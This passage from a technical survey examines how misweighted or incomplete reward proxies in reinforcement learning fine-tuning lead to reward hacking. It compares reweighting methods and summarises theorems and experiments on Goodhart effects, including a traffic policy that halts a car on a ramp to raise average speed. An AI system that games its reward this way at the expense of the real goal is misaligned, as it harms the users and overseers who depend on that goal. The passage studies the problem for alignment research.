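| 0.6 / 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.662 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 82 |
| 0.2 / 0.6 / 0.2 | 0.871 | 0.813 | 0.593 | 82 |
| 0.2 / 0.2 / 0.6 | 0.801 | 0.822 | 0.564 | 38 |

Each proxy scored lower when it had 60% of the weight than when all three had equal weights. Rombach and colleagues suggest two reasons. Their algorithm compares four diagrams at a time, and if these hardly differ in syntax, a reward based mostly on syntax gives a noisy signal. The three qualities also depend on the same structure, so changing the diagram to improve one can damage the others.

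These explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish them. A second run with a mathematically identical equal-weight reward reached only 0.869 for syntax, so results vary considerably between runs. When Llama started without training on example diagrams, equal weights also gave a syntax score of just 0.664. All three unequal weightings did better, at 0.769 to 0.867. The score of 0.662 may therefore come more from an unstable run than from the weights. For the larger Qwen 2.5 14B, giving syntax 60% of the weight didn't significantly change its syntax score.

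Qwen's other results are closer to proxy dominance. With 60% of the weight on meaning and only 20% on readability, the meaning score fell from 0.567 to 0.548 while the readability score rose from 0.923 to 0.962. Rombach and colleagues point out that a model can always improve readability by drawing a simpler diagram, but matching the meaning requires getting the particular process right.

### Whether several components make training more stable

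Extra reward components can steady training by providing a signal when another proxy provides none. If only 9% of answers are correct, a reward for accuracy alone would leave at least 47% of groups of eight answers with no signal. Adding a format reward gives many of those groups one, but this is also how format and length took over in the maths run. An extra component helps only if it rewards something that also makes progress on the main goal more likely.

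Rombach and colleagues found that one component of their reward, a score of −1 for invalid diagrams, helped Qwen. When they changed this score to 0, Qwen produced almost the same simple diagram structure for every description. Its syntax scores averaged 0.750 with a standard deviation of 0.002, compared with an average of 0.888 with the penalty. Averaging the three quality scores gives 0.754 without the penalty and 0.793 with it, so the uniform diagrams were worse even by the reward's own measure. Rombach and colleagues think the penalty preserved variety because different processes need different structures to be valid. The penalty made no significant difference for Llama.

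Training on the equally weighted reward also made Llama more consistent. The number of valid diagrams rose from 36 to 102 out of 105, and the standard deviation of readability fell from 0.085 to 0.013. However, every reward in the study had three quality components, so the study can't show how a single component would have performed. Qwen's uniform diagrams also show that low variation is not always a good sign.

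Reward components can also depend on each other. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) recommends making a multi-objective reward conditional on correctness once the policy starts hacking the reward.

### Reweighting during training

Yuan and colleagues propose changing the weights while the policy trains. Their method, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), raises the weight of rewards that are low, variable or not improving. It calculates three signals for each reward k:

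- shortfall: Sk = ln(1 + exp(5(m − mk)))
- volatility: Vk = 1 + sk / mk
- progress: Pk = ln(1 + exp(−5gk))

Here mk is the running average of reward k, m is the mean of those averages across all the rewards, sk is the reward's standard deviation, and gk is the latest change in mk. The constants are those of the maths experiments. Multiplying the signals and rescaling gives weights that sum to one:

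wk = Sk Vk Pk / (S1 V1 P1 + ... + SK VK PK)

At step 40 of the equal-weight run, accuracy averaged 0.09, and format and length averaged about 0.94. If we treat all three rewards as pass-or-fail and assume none is changing, the formula gives accuracy 96% of the weight and each of the others 2%. AMRP would therefore correct proxy dominance by moving almost all the weight to the neglected proxy, with an effective number of about 1.1. If the averages later reached 0.6 for accuracy and 0.7 for the others, the weights would even out to 44%, 28% and 28%.

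The table shows Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average scores on the three maths benchmarks. DRBO is an earlier reweighting method with two versions. The inverse version favours rewards with low scores, and the delta version favours those that have improved most recently.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Equal fixed weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
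| DRBO, inverse | 43.52 | 97.03 | 96.91 | 79.15 |
| DRBO, delta | 51.15 | 95.59 | 95.48 | 80.74 |
| AMRP | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

AMRP was the only method in the table to improve on the untrained model's accuracy, but its format and length scores were much lower than those of the other trained models. Yuan and colleagues explain that hard problems need long solutions, which can reach the token limit before the model closes its answer block. If the three rewards mattered equally, AMRP would be worse than fixed weights, with a mean of 66.75 against 75.35. Preferring AMRP means deciding that accuracy matters more, which is reasonable for maths but doesn't follow from the training statistics.

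Removing any one signal lowered accuracy to between 56% and 57%. These differences are hard to interpret because each version was run only once and the differences came largely from AIME, which has only 30 distinct problems. The 23-point gap between AMRP and fixed weights is much harder to attribute to chance. AMRP was also more accurate than fixed weights or DRBO with every setting of its constants that Yuan and colleagues tried.

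AMRP helps more on some tasks than others. For answers with citations, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's correctness score from 37.42 with fixed weights to 65.72, and its citation score from 81.00 to 85.39. For general chatbot answers, where the rewards were helpfulness, correctness and coherence, the overall score rose only from 81.01 to 81.55. Those three scores tend to rise together, so there was little imbalance to correct.

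### Other ways to rebalance

*SAW* uses a simpler statistic, the standard deviation of a reward divided by its mean:

wk = (sk / mk) / (s1 / m1 + ... + sK / mK)

A reward that nearly every answer already satisfies has a high mean and a small spread, so it gets little weight. In a tool-calling task with equal weights, the correctness reward levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, and the format reward stayed near zero until then. *SAW* moved weight to format once correctness levelled off, and format then improved faster than with equal weights.

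The gains were modest. Tool-calling accuracy rose from 32.55% to 33.53% for a small model and from 36.27% to 36.35% for a larger one. A judge model scored summaries of Reddit posts for quality and conciseness, and the total score rose from 18.20 to 18.80 out of 20.

The same experiments included the gradient method of Lu and colleagues, which scored 33.41% and 35.60% on tool calling, slightly below *SAW* in both cases. Because it computes a separate gradient for every reward, each training step took about 160% to 190% longer, compared with less than 3% longer for *SAW*.

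The target-based rule in *JudgePanel* raises a weight faster when its reward is below the target than it lowers the weight when the reward is above. This suits rewards that improve at different speeds. In the paper's training, format compliance levelled off after about 50 steps while the other three rewards were still improving.

GDPO, which *JudgePanel* builds on, rescales the scores before it combines them. For each reward, it takes the scores of all the answers to a prompt, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. It then adds up each answer's rescaled scores and normalises the totals across the batch.

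GDPO can distinguish between answers with the same total reward. Suppose one of eight answers is correct but badly formatted, four are wrong but well formatted, and three are wrong and badly formatted. The correct answer and the four well-formatted ones each have a total of 1, so GRPO treats them alike. Before its final step, GDPO gives the correct answer 2.65 − 1 = 1.65 and each well-formatted one −0.38 + 1 = 0.62. Correctness counts for more here because it is rarer in the group than good formatting.

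*SAW* points out that dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences that may only be noise. Suppose four summaries score 0.8, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 for coverage, and 0.90, 1.00, 0.95 and 0.95 for consistency. The first summary has the highest raw total. After GDPO rescales the scores, the second has the highest total, 0.84 against 0.32 for the first, because a difference of 0.1 in consistency counts for more than a difference of 0.5 in coverage. If the consistency scores are accurate only to within 0.05, the change in ranking could be due to noise.

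In Yuan and colleagues' maths experiments, GDPO with equal weights reached 52.54% accuracy, compared with 37.53% for GRPO, while keeping a format score of 86.20. Adding AMRP to GDPO raised accuracy to 57.24%, still below AMRP with GRPO. In the tool-calling experiments, GDPO with equal weights beat GRPO for the small model but did slightly worse for the larger one.

| Method | What gives a proxy more influence | Main drawback |
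|---|---|---|
| DRBO, inverse | A low score | Can favour a proxy that is simply hard to satisfy |
| DRBO, delta | Recent improvement | Can favour whatever is easiest to learn |
| AMRP | A low, variable score that isn't improving | Can favour a noisy proxy |
| *SAW* | A large spread relative to the mean | Can favour a noisy proxy |
| Lu and colleagues | Agreement with the combined gradient | More than doubles training time |
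| *JudgePanel* | A score below its target | Depends on designers choosing good targets |
| GDPO | A small spread, which rescaling magnifies | Can magnify noise |

### What training statistics can't tell

These reweighting rules can detect that a metric such as brevity is lagging, but none of them uses information about what readers value. Suppose one group of readers wants short summaries and another wants thorough ones. If the same policy summarises the same documents for both, the proxy scores are identical, so AMRP and *SAW* would calculate the same weights for both groups.

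AMRP and *SAW* can even favour a useless proxy. Suppose coverage and consistency both average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a third proxy scores each summary 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. This random proxy has a low average, varies a lot and never improves. If none of the averages is changing, AMRP would give it 85% of the weight and *SAW* would give it 86%. Li and colleagues' ENCORE reduces the weight of rules whose scores are spread widely, because it treats the spread as a sign of noise. *SAW* treats it as a sign that there is more to learn, and the spread alone can't show which is right.

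Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that AMRP doesn't check whether the rewards are valid, and Fan and colleagues state a similar limit for clipping. We can't tell from a judge's scores which criteria an answer actually satisfies, so no way of combining those scores can guarantee the correct ranking.

Training statistics are much more plentiful than human ratings, so they can show that a proxy has stopped improving long before the ratings could. Keeping the proxies balanced might also make the ratings more informative, because readers would still see summaries that differ in every quality, but these experiments didn't test that.

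Human preferences can enter as prior weights. AMRP can multiply each proxy's calculated priority by a prior, and *SAW* can do the same with its weights, so a weight learner could supply the priors from human judgements. Yuan and colleagues tested priors they chose by hand, with half the weight on accuracy. Accuracy was 60.19%, about the same as the 60.72% without the priors.

The prior only multiplies the calculated priority, so the statistics can still outweigh it. If readers' judgements had reduced the random proxy's prior to 5% and left the other two with 47.5% each, AMRP would still give the random proxy 38% of the weight. A fixed upper limit, like those in *JudgePanel*, could keep that weight lower, but someone would have to know which proxy needed the limit.

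## What happens to the real goal when one proxy dominates?

Proxy collapse does little harm if the remaining proxy captures most of what people want. The harm comes from the qualities it leaves out, because improving one quality often uses space, time or attention that another needs. Adding a main point to a summary already at its 200-word limit means cutting something else.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this trade-off mathematically. A state of the world has L attributes that people value, and utility, the model's measure of the true goal, rises with each one. A cost function also rises with each attribute, and a state is possible only if its cost stays within a fixed limit. Each attribute has a minimum level. An AI system receives a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes (J < L) and changes the state step by step to raise the proxy as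 far as it can.

Their Theorem 1 applies to any continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it includes. If the system settles at some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. To see why, suppose a missing attribute were still above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would free resources that the system could use to raise an attribute in the proxy. This would raise the proxy, so the proxy could not yet have been at its maximum.

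### A recommender with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. People care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and screen space. Ad revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

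Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the feed starts with levels of 1, 1, 7 and 7. This state is worth 16 and uses the whole limit, since the squares add up to 100. The table shows the path that raises the proxy fastest.

| Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
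| 6 | 6 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Utility rises at first, then falls below its starting value. The fall is steepest at the end, where utility drops by 1.86 points as the proxy gains its last 0.14. If the proxy were ad revenue alone, utility would still rise at first, to about 18.1, but would end at 10.

### Moderate misweighting and collapse

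The same example can show what happens when the reward includes all four attributes but weights them wrongly. Under this limit, the weighted sum is highest when the attribute levels are proportional to the weights. People value the four attributes equally, so the resulting utility is 10√N, where N is the effective number of proxies.

| Weights | Effective number | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 each | 4 | 20 |
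| 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 3.6 | 18.9 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 2 | 14.1 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.06 | 10.3 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 10 |

Doubling one weight relative to the others loses about 5% of the best possible utility, while weight collapse loses nearly half. If the other three weights stay equal, one attribute can have up to 57% of the weight before the result is worse than the starting state.

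Moderate misweighting does little damage here because each further increase in an attribute takes more resources than the last. Suppose instead that every point takes the same resources, that there are 100 points to divide among the four attributes, and that utility is the sum of the square roots of their scores, so people gain less from each extra point. A weighted sum of the scores is then highest when all 100 points go to the attribute with the largest weight, even if that weight is 0.26 and the others are just under 0.25. Utility falls from 20 under an even split to 10, so this tiny error in the weights does as much damage as putting all the weight on one attribute.

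### When the loss has no limit

Utility in the recommender example can't fall below 10 once the system has reached its maximum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 gives the condition under which optimising any incomplete proxy can do unlimited damage. For every utility level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must either be infeasible or reduce utility below u.

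If the condition holds, then for any incomplete proxy and any u, however low, optimisation eventually pushes utility below u, provided that a missing attribute can fall far enough. By compactness, one of the states with utility of at least u has the highest proxy value. From that state, the system can lower the missing attribute a little more and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. The new state has a higher proxy value than any state with utility of at least u, so its own utility must be below u. Conversely, if the condition fails, there is some incomplete proxy that the system can maximise while utility keeps returning to at least some fixed level.

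Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. Utility is x + y, the attributes must satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the proxy is happiness alone. If beauty can't go below 0, the system ends with happiness and utility both at about 4.25. If beauty can fall to −10, happiness reaches 4.32 and utility falls to −5.68. Letting beauty fall that far raises the proxy by only 0.07 while lowering utility by almost 10.

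The harm that a low score on an attribute can cause matters as much as the attribute's weight. In a medical summary, excess length mostly wastes the reader's time, while poor factual consistency could mean an invented drug dose.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The model covers proxies that leave something out, but a proxy can also fail for other reasons. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

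Regressional failure comes from measurement error. Summaries get the highest coverage scores partly because their coverage is good and partly because the scorer overrates them, so their real quality is lower than their scores suggest. No inexact measure can avoid this, but spreading the weights reduces it. Suppose each proxy measures overall quality plus its own independent error, and that quality and errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A summary's expected quality, relative to the average, is then N/(N + 1) times its composite score. A score of 2 means an expected quality of 1.5 with three equal weights, but only about 1.0 when N falls to 1.06. Spreading the weights doesn't reduce errors that the proxies share.

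When a proxy's errors are normally distributed, a higher score still means higher expected quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that whether optimizing a proxy helps the real goal depends on how often the proxy is wrong by a very large amount. If such errors are common enough, optimizing the proxy further can become useless or even harmful.

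Extremal failure occurs when optimisation moves outputs outside the range where people observed the relationship between proxy and goal. Suppose readers' satisfaction with coverage c is 3c − 2c². Satisfaction rises from 0.52 at c = 0.2 to 1.08 at c = 0.6, and a straight line through these points predicts 1.64 at full coverage (c = 1). The actual value is 1.0, lower than at c = 0.6. The relationship can also change abruptly, for example if readers give up on any summary longer than a phone screen. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that extremal failure is harder to anticipate than regressional failure, because behaviour can change sharply as optimisation gets stronger. One example of extremal failure is Tien and colleagues' robot arm, which learned from its reward model to spin at speeds rarely seen in the comparisons.

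Causal failure occurs when changing the proxy breaks its connection with the goal. High coverage may be a sign that a human writer read the document carefully, which also prevents mistakes. Training can raise coverage without preventing mistakes, for instance by teaching the assistant to copy the opening sentence of every section.

Adversarial failure involves people or systems with their own aims. If companies learn that the assistant favours coverage, they can repeat a promotional claim under several headings to make it look like a main point. Manheim and Garrabrant include badly designed incentives in this category, as in the possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. A policy that finds tricks for raising its own reward arguably belongs here too.

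The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional kind doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about.

### Misweighting in experiments

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test of wrong weights in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They define misweighting as using a proxy that includes the same considerations as the true reward but gives them the wrong relative importance. For example, a traffic controller should reduce both commuting times and acceleration, but its reward might penalise acceleration too little.

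Researchers trained policies on nine faulty rewards in simulations of traffic, a COVID-19 response, insulin treatment and an Atari game. The true reward fell in five cases: one of the four rewards with the wrong weights, three of the four that replaced one measure with another, and the one that monitored only part of the road network.

One traffic simulation used average speed as a proxy for commuting time. Small neural networks learned to let cars merge onto a highway, while larger ones stopped a car on the ramp. Average speed rose because most cars were on the highway and no longer had to slow down. But the average commute got longer because the passengers on the ramp were stuck. Pan and colleagues found four such abrupt changes as networks grew. In most of their environments, reward hacking occurred even though the proxy and true reward were strongly and positively correlated.

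The low count for misweighting is only weak reassurance, because it comes from four cases and depends mainly on varying the size of the network. For the Atari game, the summary of results lists the misweighted reward as harmless, but training on it for longer eventually lowered the true reward.

Later experiments with language models have found more serious cases. In a maths experiment by Yuan and colleagues, weighting three sound rewards equally cut average accuracy by about a third, which counts as misweighting if correct answers matter more than format and length. REMOR's fitted weights also seemed to produce worse reviews than equal weights.

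Weight can also go to something that people don't want at all. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes the learned reward as

r = αq + (1 − α)s

where q is true acceptability, s is an irrelevant feature that the preference data happened to reward, and α measures how well the reward matches the goal. With α at 0.6, an answer with q = 0.8 and s = 0.2 gets 0.56, while one with q = 0.5 and s = 0.9 gets 0.66. Training would favour the less acceptable answer. The paper also constructs a case where training lowers the rate of acceptable answers even though the reward looked predictive beforehand.

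### Almost every proxy is hackable in principle

Metric weights that are only approximately right can be unsafe to optimise. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward. They prove that, when policies can choose actions at random with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards has the same expected value for every policy.

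The reason is that expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If two rewards rise in different directions, some small change in those frequencies raises one and lowers the other, and adjusting the policy's action probabilities can produce that change if they are free to vary. Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy doesn't prevent this, because small changes in every direction are still possible from those policies.

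Suppose the true weights for summaries are 0.5 for consistency, 0.3 for coverage and 0.2 for brevity, and the learned weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. A policy that gains 0.10 in coverage and loses 0.08 in consistency raises the learned reward by 0.008 and lowers the true reward by 0.010.

Limiting the policy to a finite list of options can make wrong weights safe. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with true values of 1, 1.5 and 2 respectively. A proxy that gives each room a value of 1 is unhackable, because no set of rooms with a higher proxy value has a lower true value. If the kitchen's true value were 3, the proxy would be hackable, because the attic and bedroom together would have a higher proxy value than the kitchen alone but a true value of only 2.5.

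The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A proxy is hackable even if the harmful change is tiny or if training would never find it. The theorem therefore implies that almost no learned weights can be guaranteed safe, but it doesn't predict how much harm a given set of weights will do.

### When optimisation turns harmful

The recommender's utility rose before it fell, and geometry explains why this pattern is common. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) represent each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible policies form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Every reward rises steadily in one direction through this solid, and the angle θ between the proxy's direction and the true reward's measures how wrong the proxy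 is.

A policy that starts inside the solid can move straight in the proxy's direction. If θ is less than 90°, this also raises the true reward. When the policy reaches a face, it turns and moves along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy. The true reward may then fall, but only if θ is larger than the angle between the proxy's direction and the perpendicular to the face. The same can happen at each new face. The proxy also rises less and less for the distance moved, which makes a fall in true reward more likely as optimisation continues.

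Karwowski and colleagues tested many combinations of small simulated environments and randomly generated rewards. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. They also derived a rule for stopping before the fall, which requires an upper limit on θ. Training should stop at the first step where

(gain in proxy) / (distance moved) < sin(θ) × (length of the proxy's reward vector)

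Below this rate, at least one possible true reward within the angle θ would fall if training continued.

The rule also works on the recommender's curved limit. The proxy of ad revenue and engagement is at 45° to the true goal, so training should stop when the proxy rises at less than 71% of its fastest possible rate. This happens when all four attributes are at 5, where utility peaks at 20. A designer who set the maximum angle at 60° would stop training too early, at a utility of 19.3. Setting it at 30° would also give 19.3, because training would continue past the peak.

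In Karwowski and colleagues' tests, the rule prevented every fall. But because it guards against every true reward that the limit allows, it gave up between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. If the real angle is larger than the limit, the rule may offer no protection.

Sparse feedback makes it hard to set a reliable limit. In the earlier example, 80 ratings could easily produce weights of 0.9 and 0.1 when the true weights were equal. If we treat the two proxies as independent directions, the learned and true weight vectors are 39° apart.

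### When an imperfect proxy still helps

Optimising an imperfect proxy often improves the real goal too, at least for a while. Whether the goal ends up better served than before depends on the starting point. If the recommender started with all four attributes at 1, its utility would be 4, and even optimising ad revenue alone would raise it to 10. In one of Pan and colleagues' Atari tests, the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks generally survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also raised the true reward, the game score.

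Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, near the starting state, small gains in a proxy made of the most sensitive attributes also raise utility (Theorem 3). They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of extra cost. In the recommender example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s), which at the start is 0.5 for ad revenue and engagement and 0.07 for diversity and well-being. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the guarantee no longer applies, although designers could extend the gains by changing the proxy along the way.

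The guarantee assumes that the system never wastes resources. Without that assumption, the system could destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and only switching it off immediately would rule out a loss.

A proxy is also safe if the attributes it omits stay fixed and it scores the attributes it includes the way people value them, because every gain in the proxy is then a gain in utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that this is hard in practice, since designers would have to keep a large and mostly unknown set of attributes from changing.

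### Objections to the general argument

Neth agrees that optimising a fixed proxy often ends badly, but argues that the compactness condition in Theorem 2 is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee any harm when attributes can't fall very far. In the happiness and beauty example, optimising happiness in a world that starts at (2, 2) raises utility from 4 to 4.25. The condition is too strong because it excludes any true goal with a limit on how bad things can get. Squeezing utility into the range from 0 to 1 keeps the ranking of states, so optimising happiness still leads to a worse state than (3, 3), but the theorem no longer applies.

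Neth's replacement condition, Actual Balance, compares outcomes with the starting state. It holds if the proxy omits some attribute that starts above its minimum, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the start. By Theorem 1, if Actual Balance holds, a system that settles at the proxy's maximum ends up worse than it began. The condition is sufficient for this loss but not necessary. With well-being at zero, a recommender could still reach a utility of 17.3, above its starting utility of 16, so Actual Balance fails for well-being. It fails for diversity by the same calculation. Optimising the proxy still lowers the recommender's utility to 14.1.

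Both results are also limited to the long run and don't show how soon the harm begins. They cover only proxies that leave attributes out, which Neth distinguishes from proxies with the wrong weights. This matters for learned weights because Theorems 1 and 2 apply when the weight on something people value is exactly zero but not when it is 0.01, even though the recommender's utility was almost the same in both cases.

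Measuring the true goal also has a cost. In the recommender example, optimising the true goal gives a utility of 20 and optimising the two-attribute proxy gives 14.1, so measuring the true goal is worthwhile only if it costs less than 5.9. When that is too expensive, Neth suggests optimising the best available proxy and stopping once utility starts to fall. This requires knowing only whether utility is rising or falling, but that can be difficult to tell when effects are delayed or utility changes for other reasons.

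Noise is a further obstacle for the summarising assistant. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and the average falls by 0.3, the difference reaches two standard errors only with about 89 ratings from before the fall and 89 from after it. That is about 178 ratings, and the assistant receives only about 154 in the whole run.

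## Can a system act well while unsure of the weights?

When there are too few ratings to show that training has begun to do harm, designers can keep every set of weights that fits the ratings reasonably well instead of relying on a single estimate. They can then look for a policy that performs acceptably under all or most of these sets.

### Average weights and worst-case weights

When two proxies usually rise and fall together, very different weights can fit a few dozen ratings. Suppose weights of 0.9 for coverage and 0.1 for factual consistency fit exactly as well as 0.1 and 0.9. The designers can keep the current summarising policy or switch to one of two others. The table shows changes from the current policy in standard deviations.

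| Policy | Coverage | Consistency | Reward, weights 0.9 / 0.1 | Reward, weights 0.1 / 0.9 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thorough | +3 | −1 | 2.6 | −0.6 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Balanced | +0.8 | +0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The thorough policy has the highest average reward, but the balanced policy has the best worst case. The balanced policy earns 1.8 less than the thorough one if the first weights are right and 1.4 more if the second are. Any weights between the two sets give each policy a reward between its values in the two columns, so the designers only need to check the extremes.

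Averaging the two rewards gives the same result as first averaging the weights to 0.5 and 0.5. A learner that plans with the average reward therefore behaves as if it were certain of the average weights. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) uses this approach after combining evidence from several hand-written rewards, although it mentions risk-averse planning as an alternative.

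The worst-case rule has the opposite fault, because it ignores how likely each set of weights is. If the ratings made the first weights 95% likely, the thorough policy's average would rise to 2.44, but the rule would still choose the balanced policy. A rule that only required a good result under sets of weights with a combined probability of 90% would choose the thorough policy.

### Inverse Reward Design

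The best-known method of this kind starts from a reward that a designer wrote by hand. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat that reward as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. If v is the written set of weights and w the true set,

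P(v | w) ∝ exp(β × w·φ(v))

Here φ(v) lists the average proxy scores that the agent gets by optimising v in the training environment, and w·φ(v) is their sum weighted by w. The number β sets how reliably the designer picks a good reward. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each possible true set of weights after seeing v:

P(w | v) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ(v)) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of w before seeing v, and Z(w) sums the exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written. Calculating Z(w) exactly would require working out the agent's behaviour for each of those rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it, either with a sample of rewards or by treating v as if the designer had demonstrated, about β times, the behaviour that v produces.

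Suppose a designer tests a robot on a map of grass and dirt, and the robot later meets lava. The first map had no lava, so no reward could have led the robot into it. The weight on lava therefore cancels out of the formula and stays as uncertain as before. Similarly, if coverage and consistency scores were identical on every training document, the written reward would be as good evidence for weights of 0.9 on coverage and 0.1 on consistency as for the reverse.

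The experiments used this robot in a simulated grid. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a separate input for each type of terrain. Another version had two sensors whose readings matched in training but differed on lava, which one of them registered as the target. In the hardest versions, the robot received only 50 numbers per square, and the reward came either from a regression on 1,000 examples of safe terrain or from a classifier trained without any examples of lava.

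In an experiment without human designers, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sampled weights from the posterior and planned for the worst of them. Their robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. The improvement was most reliable when the inputs identified the terrain directly. Using classifiers made the task much harder for both robots. The literal robot suffered because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for the target. With classifiers, the written reward was also no longer a weighted sum of the 50 numbers, so the cautious robot had more difficulty inferring the weights and how uncertain they were.

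A system can take the worst case over a whole route or at each step. Suppose one step scores 2.6 and −0.6 under two sets of weights, and the next scores −0.6 and 2.6. The route scores 2.0 under either set, but taking the worst case at each step gives −1.2. The stepwise version is more pessimistic, yet it worked better in the experiments. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because a limited sample rarely includes one set of weights that is bad for every type of terrain. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the general aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the sampled weights.

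Worst-case planning also depends on which behaviour is scored as zero. If the table measured changes from the thorough policy, that policy would score 0 under both sets of weights and the balanced policy would score −1.8 under the first. The worst-case rule would then choose the thorough policy. In the robot experiments, the best reference point was the average behaviour from training, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training maps.

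A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good things, such as the giant pot of gold in an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Their method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the available inputs and that designers make mistakes independently, without a shared bias. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, doesn't require a weighted sum, but the true reward must still be among the candidate rewards.

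### Staying close to a known policy

Another approach limits how far training can move the policy from a base policy whose behaviour people already know, such as the language model before reinforcement learning. This doesn't require a list of possible weights.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. They define reward hacking as occurring when optimising the proxy lowers the true reward below its level under the base policy. This definition is less strict than Skalse and colleagues', under which almost every proxy is hackable.

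Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the change in true reward:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. The term χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the policy has moved. For a language model that writes one answer, it is

χ² = average of (new probability / old probability) − 1

over the answers that the new policy writes. The more common measure, KL divergence, averages the logarithm of the same ratio. Both are zero if the policy hasn't changed. An answer that becomes 1,000 times as likely counts as 1,000 in the first average but only 6.9 in the second, so χ² penalises unusual answers much more heavily.

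The theorem leads to a new training target, the proxy reward minus λ√χ². The coefficient λ is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation, so a proxy that correlates better with the true reward needs a smaller penalty.

The penalty would have blocked the harmful policy in the earlier example of two proxies with a correlation of 0.95. That policy raised coverage by 2 standard deviations and lowered consistency by 3. If the scores are normally distributed and only their averages shift, the KL divergence is 125 and the χ² divergence exceeds 10¹⁰⁰.

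Designers also need fewer ratings to estimate the correlation r than to divide the weight between similar proxies. If r is about 0.7 and the ratings contain little noise, 80 ratings give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.06. Noise in the ratings makes the correlation look weaker than it is, which errs on the side of caution. But the estimate will be too high if designers reuse the ratings they used to fit the weights.

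For systems that take many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues measure departure by how often the policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. Comparing only the choice of action can miss problems that build up over many steps. In an insulin simulation, giving slightly less insulin each time eventually moved the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

They tested the penalty in five environments, with five random seeds for each setting. The table shows the median true reward (higher is better) for the best penalty strength.

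| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not reported |
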